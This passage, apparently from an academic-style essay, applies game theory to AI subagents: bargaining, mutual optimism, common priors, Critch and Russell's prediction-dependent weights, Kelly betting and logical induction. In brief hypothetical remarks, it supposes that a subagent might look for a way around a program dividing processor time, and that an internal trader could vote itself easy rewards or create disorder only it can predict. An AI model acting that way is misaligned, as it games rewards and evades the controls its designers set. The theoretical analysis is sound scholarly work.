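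They prefer a standard model in which one side, John, makes an offer and the other, David, either accepts it or fights. David is either strong, with a 0.75 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.25 chance. Only David knows which, but both start with the same prior. A fight again costs each of them 0.1, so a strong David accepts 0.65 or more, and a weak David accepts 0.15 or more. John can offer 0.65 and be sure of peace, or offer 0.15 and risk a fight.

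| Prior probability that David is strong | John's estimate of his own chance | John's estimate plus a strong David's | John's payoff from offering 0.65 | John's expected payoff from offering 0.15 | What happens if David is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | fight |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.36 | fight |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | peace |

John makes the low offer whenever the probability that David is strong is below 5/7. Two rational parties with a common prior can therefore end up in a fight that destroys 0.2.

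Slantchev and Tarar call John optimistic when this probability is below the threshold, and David optimistic when he is strong. With these definitions, a fight occurs exactly when both are optimistic. But the threshold is the point below which John does better by making the low offer, so the definition of his optimism already includes his decision to risk a fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that when either side can choose to fight, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war. The table partly supports them. In the last row, the estimates add up to more than one and there is no fight. In the middle row, the sum exceeds one by less than the total cost of 0.2, so both sides would prefer certain divisions to a fight, given what each believes. John could offer 0.67 and keep 0.33, which is more than the 0.30 he expects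 from fighting. He offers 0.15 because he hopes David is weak. This fight happens because John doesn't know how little David would accept, and optimism alone does not explain it.

Fey and Ramsay also disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about whether John is still optimistic just before the fight. Once David rejects 0.15, John knows that David is strong and would gladly offer 0.65. Fey and Ramsay conclude that John is no longer optimistic and that only the rules of the game prevent a settlement. Slantchev and Tarar answer that John may still be optimistic if David could have more than two levels of strength. Suppose David's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. John first offers 0.15. If David refuses, the two higher levels are equally likely, and John would rather risk an offer of 0.4 than guarantee peace with 0.65.

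They also ask what would happen if John could always reopen talks after a rejection. If John already had most of the processor time, he could make worthless offers forever, and David could never fight for more. John would then have no reason to concede anything. So the possibility of a fight also gives David his chance of better terms.

Which model suits subagents depends on what a fight inside the system would involve. A contest needs mutual consent if both subagents must ask a central process before it will run their plans and give control to the better one. But most ways of causing damage don't need consent. John can veto every pizza swap or fill up shared memory whether or not David agrees. Unless something prevents this, subagents look more like Slantchev and Tarar's states.

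However, a program that controls access to the processor could realistically impose a division on both subagents, even though such a power seems unrealistic between states. Fey and Ramsay's conclusion might then hold because of the system's design, even if the subagents would prefer to fight. Someone would still have to choose the division, and a subagent that expected to get more by fighting would have a reason to look for a way around the program.

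### Why lasting optimism need not delay agreement

A single fight ends the dispute, but subagents that make many decisions together may bargain for a long time. Each could hold out now because it expects a stronger position later. Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, finds that such optimism causes much less delay than one might expect, as long as the optimism lasts.

In his model, chance picks one of two parties in each round to propose a division. If the other refuses, the prize shrinks and they go to the next round. Being picked is the only advantage either party can have, and they disagree about how likely each is to be picked. Each knows the other's beliefs, so there is no private information.

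Suppose the prize loses 30% of its value each round and disappears after the last one, and John and David are each certain of making every remaining offer. If there are only two rounds, each expects to take the whole prize in the second, which is worth 0.7 of the prize in the first. Together they demand 1.4, so they wait. With four rounds, they agree immediately:

| Round | Share each demands, given what he expects from waiting | Total | Result |
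|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | the proposer takes everything |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 | no agreement |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 | agreement, and the proposer keeps 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.714 | agreement |

In round 2, both know that disagreement would mean waiting until round 4. Each still expects to win everything then, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to him now. The proposer therefore has to offer the other 0.49 and keeps 0.51, only 0.02 more than he expects from waiting. John is certain in round 1 that he will propose in round 2, but he also knows that David's optimism will let him keep only 0.51, which isn't worth waiting for.

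Yildiz expresses this in an equation. Let Sₜ be the sum of the shares the two expect at the start of round t, δ the fraction of the prize that survives each round, and yₜ their optimism, which is the sum of their probabilities of being picked minus one. Whenever they would agree in round t,

Sₜ = 1 + yₜ(1 − δSₜ₊₁)

The term in brackets is the proposer's gain from not having to wait. High expectations for the next round make this gain small, so even extreme optimism about being picked adds little to what the parties expect. If Sₜ₊₁ is between 1 and 1/δ and neither side has become pessimistic, Sₜ must also be in that range. The parties therefore agree in the round before, and the argument repeats back to the first round.

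If the prize shrinks by 10% each round and both parties know their optimism will last through nine rounds, they will agree in the first round. The theorem assumes that the parties learn nothing about later rounds from who gets picked in one round.

Optimism can cause delay when these conditions fail:

- A deadline is near. If the prize shrinks by 10% a round and the last round is three rounds away, the parties wait for it when their probabilities of making the final offer add up to more than about 1.37. A sudden loss of optimism has a similar effect.
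- The parties expect to learn. Yildiz shows in *Waiting to Persuade* that each may wait because he expects the evidence to prove him right and the other to give in. The wait can cost them about 17% of the prize.
- One party does not know what the other believes. He may then make a low offer that only some opponents would accept, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model, or pretend to be more optimistic than he is.
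- Three or more parties have to agree. Ali found that even constant optimism can then cause delays, though their cost shrinks towards zero as offers become more frequent.

The most important exception for fights is optimism about an outside option, which a party can take without the other's consent. Suppose John and David are each certain that walking away next round would get him 0.6 of the original prize, and waiting reduces the value of that share by 10%, to 0.54. Each then demands at least 0.54 now. Together the demands exceed the whole prize, so they cannot agree, however many rounds remain. David's stubbornness doesn't reduce what John expects to get, because John doesn't plan to make a deal with him. A fight over processor time is an outside option if either subagent can start it. Lasting optimism is therefore much less dangerous when subagents are haggling over future decision weight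 than when each thinks it could seize control.

Better contracts can also prevent delay. In Yildiz's model of bargaining over risky assets, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium outcome, even between optimistic parties, if they can produce every efficient allocation throughout the bargaining. Subagents that could divide the prize now and bet separately on their disagreement would have less reason to wait.

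### What a common prior leaves unsolved

Even if shared training gave subagents a common prior, they could still waste resources because they can hide what they know. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result about this in 1983. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. Their values are independent, either could turn out to value it more, and they have a common prior over these values. No procedure can make them trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

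A procedure has to rely on what the parties report. The buyer gains by understating his value and the seller by overstating hers, and any rule that removes these incentives also prevents some trades that would benefit both. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For the same reason, a subagent that needs more memory could fail to get it from one that hardly uses it.

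People in a dispute are also tempted to mislead each other. Slantchev and Tarar point out that a trader with good private information wants to look weak, so that others will bet against him. In a dispute, however, a weak David wants to look strong, so that John will offer more. A strong David therefore can't prove his strength by announcing it, and may have to take a risk that a weak David would avoid. Fey and Ramsay report that in some cases where either side can start a war, no procedure can guarantee peace.

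Such losses are different from speculative conflict, which happens because the parties' priors differ. Yildiz notes one difference that an observer might be able to detect. When optimism causes a delay before a deadline, both parties know from the start that they will wait, whereas hidden information only makes delay possible, and typically some types of party would agree at once.

Full disclosure can prevent a fight caused by private information, but not one caused only by different priors. If John could read David's records in the offer game, he would offer 0.65 to a strong David and 0.15 to a weak one, and they would never fight. If their estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 came only from different priors, John and David could show each other everything they knew and still have no division that both would accept.

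## Models of one agent built from parts with different priors

Subagents can avoid disputing each decision by agreeing in advance on one policy for the whole system. If they have a common prior, they lose nothing by choosing a policy that gives each of them a fixed weight in decisions. If their priors differ, they may all prefer a policy that includes bets between them.

### Fixed weights under a common prior

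Suppose the members of a group agree on all probabilities, and both the members and the group maximise expected utility. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

Critch and Russell derive the same rule for their machine. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one of the machine's two parties without being worse for the other. When the parties have a common prior, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ for some fixed weights.

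For the pizza committee, let w be John's weight and 1 − w David's. Pepperoni is worth 3 to John and 2 to David, so its score is 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w. Anchovy is worth 1 to John and 3 to David, so its score is w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w. The committee prefers pepperoni when w is above 1/3. John and David may bargain over w, but once they agree on it, nothing they learn about the world gives the committee a reason to change it.

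### Why one belief and one utility function are not enough

Suppose John thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and David thinks it is 0.4. The committee has to choose between two standing orders.

| Standing order | Utility John expects | Utility David expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni if it rains, anchovy if it is dry | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Anchovy if it rains, pepperoni if it is dry | 1.4 | 2.4 |

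Both men prefer the first order, but for opposite reasons. John expects rain and wants pepperoni. David expects a dry day and wants anchovy.

A committee with a single probability of rain and a single utility function would prefer the first order only if it sided with the same man on both questions. If it took David's view of the weather and John's view of the pizza, it would choose the order that both men reject.

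Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that this problem is general. A group that combines its members' probabilities and utilities separately cannot always respect their unanimous preferences, unless it gives one member a dictatorial role. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a related theorem that Mongin published in 1995. Suppose a composite has one prior and one utility function, and always follows its members when they all strictly prefer the same option. Under some technical conditions, either its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. If it must also follow them when some are indifferent and the others agree, no such composite exists.

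The problem remains even when the two men nearly agree, because Mongin's theorem allows us to divide events as finely as we like. Suppose John gave rain a probability of 0.51 and David gave it 0.50. John would then give a probability of about 0.505, and David 0.495, to the event that it rains and a number drawn at random from 1 to 100 is not 100. A standing order that depended on this event would again appeal to both men for opposite reasons.

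Letting members hold a range of priors instead of one does not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that, under its two unanimity conditions, a group can respect everyone's preferences only if all members have the same single prior. If they share a range of priors, one member has to determine both the group's tastes and its beliefs.

### Weights that depend on predictions

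Critch and Russell avoid the impossibility by giving up the requirement that the composite have one belief. Their machine uses Alice's beliefs to work out how good a policy is for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to work out how good it is for Bob. They derive its decision weights as follows:

1. Represent each policy by two numbers, the utility Alice expects from it under her prior and the utility Bob expects under his. The machine can choose between policies at random, so these points fill a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this set and maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights.
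2. Split each expectation into a sum over the observations the machine might make. For an observation o, Alice's sum contains P₁(o), the probability her prior gives to o, multiplied by the utility she would expect after seeing o. Bob's sum contains P₂(o) in the same way.
3. The machine can choose its response to one observation without restricting its response to any other. After it sees o, it should therefore maximise w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

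So the rule multiplies each party's original weight by the probability the party's prior assigned to the machine's observations. If the machine's actions affect what it observes, the rule uses the probability of the observations given those actions, so Alice gains no weight merely for predicting what the machine would do.

In the cake example, Alice gives probability 0.9 to a red cake and 0.1 to a green one, and Bob gives the reverse. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

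No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27, because the colour affects neither party's utility:

| Fixed weight on Alice's utility | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these actions. Even if it uses the colour to break the tie, one of the parties cannot expect more than 20.

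If the cake turns out to be red, Critch and Russell's rule multiplies Alice's weight of 0.5 by 0.9 and Bob's weight of 0.5 by 0.1, the probabilities they had given to red. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets it all. If Alice and Bob had a common prior, the rule would multiply both weights by the same number and their ratio would never change. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case of the rule.

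A small difference in priors may not change the decision. If Alice gave red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gave it 0.4, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. Half a cake is worth two-thirds as much as a whole one, so Alice needs a weight above 2/3 to get it all. But the effect of a small difference can grow with repeated observations. If each expects the colours of successive cakes to be independent, ten red cakes in a row would make Alice's weight about 58 times Bob's.

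The composite can still look like a single agent. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the robot behaves as if it gave red a probability of 1/2, cared mostly about Alice when the cake was red, and cared mostly about Bob when it was green. Mongin's theorem does not apply to it, because Mongin assumes that utilities don't depend on the state. An observer who didn't know about Alice and Bob could mistake the settling of their bet for a peculiar value about cake colours.

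*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* warns that this change of weights resembles Bayesian updating algebraically but means something different. The robot gives Alice more cake because the policy that both parties preferred beforehand requires it, and it need not conclude that she understands cakes better.

Bob has no reason to like that policy once he has seen a red cake. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets are settled. A subagent that can block the system's actions might do so after losing a bet, which would return the subagents to wasteful conflict.

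### Betting as Bayesian learning

A market can produce the same change of weights without anyone planning it. Suppose John and David each have a decision weight of 0.5 and still give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. They can spend their weight on tickets that pay 1 if it rains and tickets that pay 1 if it is dry.

Suppose also that each wants to maximise the expected logarithm of his weight. This is Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who studied it at Bell Labs in the 1950s. The usual argument for it is that someone who makes enough bets this way will almost certainly end up richer than someone who consistently bets differently.

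If the price of a rain ticket is π and a bettor with probability p for rain spends a share s of his weight on rain tickets, then his weight is multiplied by s/π if it rains and by (1 − s)/(1 − π) if it is dry. He therefore chooses s to maximise

p log(s/π) + (1 − p) log((1 − s)/(1 − π))

The maximum is at s = p, whatever the price. John spends 80% of his weight on rain tickets and David spends 40% of his.

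| | Weight before | Spent on rain | Spent on dry | Weight after rain | Weight after a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| David | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

The two men spend a total of 0.6 on rain tickets, which together pay 1 if it rains, so the price of a ticket that pays 1 is 0.6. This price is the average of their probabilities of rain, weighted by their decision weights. John spent 0.4 of the 0.6, so if it rains he receives 2/3 of the payout, and his new weight is 2/3.

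A single person who gives John's and David's forecasts a probability of 0.5 each of being right gives rain a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it rains, Bayes' rule raises her probability for John's forecast to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3. Her probabilities for the two forecasts equal the two men's decision weights, however many days they bet.

To an outsider, the pair also bets like one Kelly bettor with a probability of 0.6. This is a special property of Kelly betting. If an outsider offered even odds and each man instead staked everything on the outcome he thought more likely, John's bet on rain would cancel David's bet against it, whereas a single bettor with a probability of 0.6 would stake everything on rain.

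We can describe any Bayesian who is unsure between hypotheses as a group of subagents with different priors. The system can learn through bets between these subagents, and their different priors need not mean that anything has gone wrong. The bets change whose forecasts the system relies on, but they change what it tries to achieve only if the subagents have different goals.

If John and David had the same prior and the same information, they would spend equal shares on rain, and their weights would never change. The system could still learn by conditioning their common prior on what it observed, but it could not learn which of the two to trust.

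### Averaging and multiplying beliefs

A weighted average of probabilities is a poor summary when the parts have seen different things. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 1% of the balls are white and each person happens to draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, and so gives a probability of 0.01. Any average of their probabilities is also 0.01. But someone who knows the set-up and hears both probabilities can infer that both people drew white, and so be certain that the number of white balls is even.

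These two people have a common prior, and they would correct their mistake if they announced their probabilities to each other. A composite that averaged their opinions without letting them exchange information would get the answer badly wrong. Critch and Russell assume that the parties already know each other's beliefs, but they suggest that future work could help parties share information first, perhaps in return for a change in their weights.

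Lee and colleagues multiply the subagents' beliefs instead of averaging them, and ask when every subagent does better under the combined distribution than under its own. A subagent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, so it does better when outcomes it considers likely become more common.

With only two outcomes, the subagents cannot all benefit. John gives rain a probability of 0.8 and David gives it 0.4, so John would like the composite to give rain more than 0.8 and David would like it to give rain less than 0.4. The composite's probability lies between theirs, so both lose. If their probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, both would want rain to be more likely, but only David would benefit.

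With three outcomes, both can gain. Suppose these are the probabilities for the next topping:

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| David | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Multiplied, with equal weights | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Averaged, with equal weights | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplication makes sausage more likely because it penalises any topping that either man considers very unlikely. Each man's expected score rises from about −0.36 to −0.32, whereas averaging lowers it to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one subagent without harming another, and compare averaging to choosing one subagent at random to act as dictator.

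Subagents with different priors can therefore still gain by combining, even without betting. John and David gain here because they agree about sausage. But their weights do not change after an observation, so this model does not explain how a system could learn which of its parts to trust.

### Markets with many traders

In the rain market, both bettors have a probability for everything at stake. Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires much less of its parts. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Ordinary Bayesian theory handles such statements badly because an ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of what it knows.

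Each statement has a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell tickets according to past prices. Every day the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds another trader to the market and limits how much each one can lose.
2. It combines all the traders' orders into one.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order could make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.
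4. It publishes these prices as its probabilities, and checks whether any more statements have been proved or refuted.

No trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from this market while risking only a limited loss. For example, if the prices of some recognisable class of true statements stayed too low, a trader could keep buying them until the prices rose. For digits of π that take too long to compute, the price of each possible digit settles near 1/10 if no fast program can predict them better than chance.

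A trader can specialise in one kind of statement and ignore the rest, and it does not need a prior. Yet the prices converge to probabilities that are consistent with one another. A composite can therefore have better-organised beliefs than any of its parts. However, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

A looser model of a rational agent extends such a market to actions and values. Its internal traders take part in three institutions:

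- a prediction market about what the agent will observe;
- an auction for control of its actions over the next few steps;
- an election that decides which actions earn reward and which states have value.

Traders earn money by predicting well and by taking actions that bring reward, and they spend it on control, votes and computation. Traders that perform similar computations can save money by merging. The model is not supported by theorems, as logical induction is, but it makes the link between prediction and power explicit. Traders that predict well have more money to spend on votes, so their values come to dominate.

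A trader that controlled the agent's actions could abuse this link by creating disorder that only it could predict, or by voting for rewards that were easy for it to earn. Competition offers some protection, because other traders would notice the easy rewards and bid up the price of control. The election could also make each extra vote more expensive than the last. But a trader that already held most of the money might keep its position indefinitely, unless the system gave money to newcomers or sometimes tried actions at random.

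### When betting favours the more accurate part

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that markets transfer wealth to people with better forecasts if traders are equally patient and the market is complete, meaning that traders can bet on everything that matters. Those who predict accurately eventually drive out those who don't, whatever their attitudes to risk. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later extended this result to any Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy with bounded resources.

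In an efficient allocation, each trader's share depends on an initial weight multiplied by the probability the trader gave to everything that has happened, as in Critch and Russell's rule. So if that probability becomes tiny compared with another trader's, the trader's share tends to zero.

The best forecaster in this sense is the one who gives the highest probability to the whole record, who may not be the one who seems closest to the truth. Suppose each day has an independent 60% chance of rain. John's forecast of 0.8 and David's of 0.4 are equally far from 0.6. Each rainy day doubles John's weight relative to David's, and each dry day divides it by three. On average, the logarithm of the ratio changes by 0.6 log 2 − 0.4 log 3 ≈ −0.024 a day, so David eventually has almost all the weight.

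In this example, betting makes the composite less accurate. With equal weights, it gave rain the correct probability of 0.6, but as betting shifts weight to David, that probability falls towards 0.4. Betting favours the best single subagent, which can be less accurate than a mixture with fixed weights. The harm is limited because the composite always gives the record at least half the probability David gives it. If one subagent had believed the correct 0.6 from the start, the weight would eventually have shifted to it instead.

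In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, where traders all save the same fixed share of their wealth, a trader with correct beliefs can lose out to one with false beliefs whose investments happen to be closer to those of a Kelly bettor. For instance, a subagent that correctly gave rain a probability of 0.6 but staked all its weight on rain would lose everything on the first dry day.

Patience can also outweigh accuracy. David's advantage over John is only about 2.4% a day. If David used up 3% of his weight each day on computation while John used none, John would win despite his worse forecasts. Blume and Easley found that in an incomplete market, traders with false beliefs can survive and even drive out those with correct ones. For example, an unjustified pessimist may save more than anyone else, while nobody can offer a bet that exposes the mistake.

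Subagents inside a machine could violate any of these conditions. They might have no way to bet on distant events, and some might use much more computation than others. They might also gain decision weight from forecasts on one topic and use it on another. So a subagent's large weight is evidence of good predictions only if the internal bets cover the relevant questions and the subagents stake sensible amounts.

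### Whether to honour the bets

John and David both want the first standing order, but their reasons contradict each other. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that their agreement gives an outside decision-maker no reason to do what they want.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life. Everyone else wants it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening that way of life. An aid agency that built the bridge because everyone favoured it would be sure to disappoint one group. *Philippe Mongin*, a tribute to him, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

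Mongin considers a rule that respects unanimity only when the parties agree about both probabilities and utilities. This rule would avoid his impossibility theorem, but he rejects it too, because a Bayesian observer would have to accept any probability judgement that the parties share, which would be a mistake in the urn example.

He extends the objection to cases without uncertainty, where people favour the same project for different features. This seems to go too far. If John likes sausage pizza for the meat and David likes it for the salt, the committee still has good reason to order it, since neither man will find out that he was wrong.

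Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to speculative bets. They point out that a bet on next year's oil price can have the same mathematical form as a swap of apples for bananas. But the fruit swap can benefit both sides without anyone being mistaken, while the bettors cannot both be right about the probability.

Under their criterion, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The parties do not have to hold that belief. In their example, Agnes gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of success, while an investor, Barry, gives it 0.3. He puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal meets the criterion because both would want it even if both put the chance of success at 0.9. It shares risk and does not depend on their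 difference in beliefs.

The cake bet fails because no single probability p of a red cake would lead both parties to prefer it. Both 30p and 30(1 − p) would have to exceed 20, but they add up to 30. The first standing order also fails, since John would prefer it only if the probability of rain were above one half, and David only if it were below.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe put the probability at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to check. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, though together they were certain to lose $50.

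Brunnermeier and colleagues propose that a planner consider every belief between those of the parties. If an arrangement has lower total welfare than an alternative under all these beliefs, the planner can reject it without deciding who is right. With equal weights, the cake bet always produces a total utility of 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake, so the planner can reject the bet. The planner can also reject a fight over processor time between two risk-neutral subagents because, like the pillow bet, it involves a certain loss.

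The test does not always give an answer. With equal weights, the first standing order has a higher total than the second if the probability of rain is above 1/2, and a lower total if it is below. John's and David's beliefs lie on either side of 1/2, so the planner cannot rank the two orders. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses the further problem that the planner may suspect everyone's beliefs are wrong, as John's and David's both were about the weather.

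Defenders of the parties' own beliefs can reply that differences in probability deserve the same respect as differences in taste. In Leonard Savage's theory, both probabilities and utilities come from a person's choices. On one reading, they are only parts of a mathematical description of those choices, so there is no reason to honour one and override the other. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise unreasonable ones, but don't ask them what to like. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, concede that the no-betting criterion may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian.

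A second reply is that the case for overriding subagents' bets is weaker if training gives them different but reasonable priors. Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that disagreement comes from errors such as overconfidence, and they deliberately leave out differences in prior beliefs. They acknowledge the argument, which they credit to Morris, that rational people may have different priors just as they have different attitudes to risk.

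Critch and Russell give a practical reason for a shared machine to honour the parties' bets. Parties will share a machine only if they expect to do better than they would with separate ones, and they all expect to do better with a machine that settles their bets. Critch and Russell hope this could make countries more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race each other to build one. But subagents created by training did not choose to join the system, so this reason applies to them only if they could leave or obstruct it.

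Bets between subagents can also protect the whole agent from outsiders like the one who could profit from the ticket on matching types. Easwaran and Stern discuss a similar case in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, in which a bookie is sure to win $1 from a couple who disagree about the chance of rain. The philosopher David Christensen, who devised the example, thinks it doesn't oblige the couple to agree. Easwaran and Stern argue that a group has reason to make its beliefs cohere when its members share a value and can coordinate their actions. Subagents that draw on the same resources often meet both conditions.

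John and David can remove the bookie's opportunity without changing their beliefs. After they have made their Kelly bets, each would pay 0.6 for another very small rain ticket, so an outsider can no longer buy from one at a low price and sell to the other at a high one. John still thinks rain is more likely than David does, but he already has much more to gain from it.

Learning is probably the best reason to allow some bets. If John and David value their weights logarithmically, the rain bet lowers their total utility under every belief, so it fails the test of Brunnermeier and colleagues. Yet the same bet carries out a Bayesian update. Brunnermeier and colleagues also recognise that speculation can be useful because the hope of winning gives people a reason to gather information, an incentive that a common prior removes.

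A designer could try to keep the learning without the transfer of power by giving each subagent a weight for its forecasts that changes with its record and a separate, fixed weight for its goals. The composite would then have one belief and one utility function, so it would sometimes reject policies that all its subagents preferred. It would split the cake equally whatever the colour, and Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27. Before seeing the cake, however, they might agree that Alice would give Bob her half if it was green and Bob would give Alice his half if it was red. The robot's equal division would then no longer determine who got the cake.

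## Arguments on whether a shared origin makes a shared prior

Models of composite agents take the subagents' priors as given. We have to define a trained subagent's prior before we can tell whether shared training produces a common one, because different definitions can give opposite answers.

### What counts as a trained subagent's prior

A neural network consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from random weights, which a program generates from a number called a random seed, and adjusts them until the network predicts its training data well. The finished network then receives new inputs. Its prior could therefore be any of these:

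- the starting point, meaning whatever it would have predicted before training;
- the finished weights, which determine how it will respond to every possible input;
- the probabilities it gives before it sees its present input.

Suppose John and David are subagents that predict whether a pizza order will include anchovy. Each counts the orders in his training data and adds a few imaginary orders, which represent his initial assumptions. His probability is the share of all these orders, real and imaginary, that include anchovy.

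| Case | Subagent | Imaginary anchovy orders | Real anchovy orders | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different data | John | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.70 |
| | David | 1 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 0.30 |
| Different starts, little data | John | 1 of 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| | David | 9 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 0.72 |
| Different starts, much data | John | 1 of 2 | 400 of 800 | 0.500 |
| | David | 9 of 10 | 400 of 800 | 0.505 |

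If "prior" means the starting point, John and David have a common prior when only their data differ, and different priors when they start differently. If it means the weights at the end of training, they have different priors when their data differ, but almost the same prior when they start differently and then see the same 800 orders.

Two subagents can give the same probabilities before an input even if their weights differ. Suppose the pizzeria opens only on Fridays and Saturdays, and the subagents John and David both think each day equally likely. Before they know the day, both give anchovy a probability of 0.5. On Fridays John raises this to 0.8 and David to 0.6, and on Saturdays John lowers it to 0.2 and David to 0.4. To find the disagreement before they know the day, we would have to ask them about combinations, such as a Friday order with anchovy.

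A network might not have a prior in this sense. If John says 0.8 on Fridays and 0.4 on Saturdays, and the two days are equally likely, a Bayesian in his position would say 0.6 before knowing the day. If John says 0.5 instead, no single distribution produces all three answers. Training could easily leave a network with this kind of inconsistency, because it may never require the network to answer without an input.

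Bets between finished subagents depend on what they believe now and what each might still learn, as Hellman and Pintér's five-state example showed. The starting point matters less directly. It could explain why their beliefs are compatible, but only if training changed those beliefs the way evidence should.

### Aumann's case and its critics

Economists have debated a similar question about people. In a 1987 paper on games, Aumann asks why economists let people have different utility functions but usually give them the same probabilities. His first answer is that probabilities, unlike tastes, can be biased. Gilboa and colleagues also drew this contrast. His second answer is that differences in probability should come from differences in information, a view he had earlier attributed to Harsanyi.

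The first answer shows that some probabilities are better than others, but not that each body of evidence supports only one. After eight orders, John's probability is 0.50 and David's is 0.72 because they started with different assumptions about a pizzeria neither knew anything about. David's assumption looks rather strong, but it is hard to say exactly how many imaginary orders a reasonable subagent should start with.

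Morris discusses the comparison between priors and tastes in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). Savage's theory derives both utilities and probabilities from a person's choices, and it doesn't require two people to share either. Morris also describes a more empirical objection, that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, which a common prior would seem to prevent. Lederman's examples weaken this objection by showing that people with a common prior can knowingly disagree if they lack common knowledge of which prior they share.

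In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul raised a different problem in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*. He considered two ways to interpret the prior in Aumann's model:

- The model may simply describe what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. In that case there was never an earlier stage at which anyone held the prior, and it is unclear what it means to assume that everyone held the same one.
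- The model may describe a real earlier stage. Gul calls this interpretation distinctively non-Bayesian, and he finds the common prior assumption problematic under it.

Trained subagents don't fit either half of this dilemma well. They do have an earlier stage, since someone could save a copy of the network before training. But a network with random weights produces noise, which is hard to regard as a set of beliefs. The subagents develop recognisable beliefs only after the stage at which they might have shared a prior.

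Aumann replied to Gul in the same year. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, summarises his position as the claim that common knowledge of rationality implies common priors, because rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. This restates the claim that the critics reject. Aumann's 1987 paper offers a version that does not need an earlier stage. It suggests adding to Savage's theory the axiom that, if rationality is common knowledge, risk-averse people with exactly the same information never bet against each other. The axiom is at least a claim about behaviour, but someone who accepts different priors has no reason to accept it.

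Other economists tried to define a common prior without an earlier stage. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, look for conditions on present beliefs that could replace that stage. The equivalence between a common prior and the absence of mutually acceptable bets also allows a definition based on present beliefs. These approaches answer the complaint that the assumption is meaningless, but they give no reason to expect it to be true.

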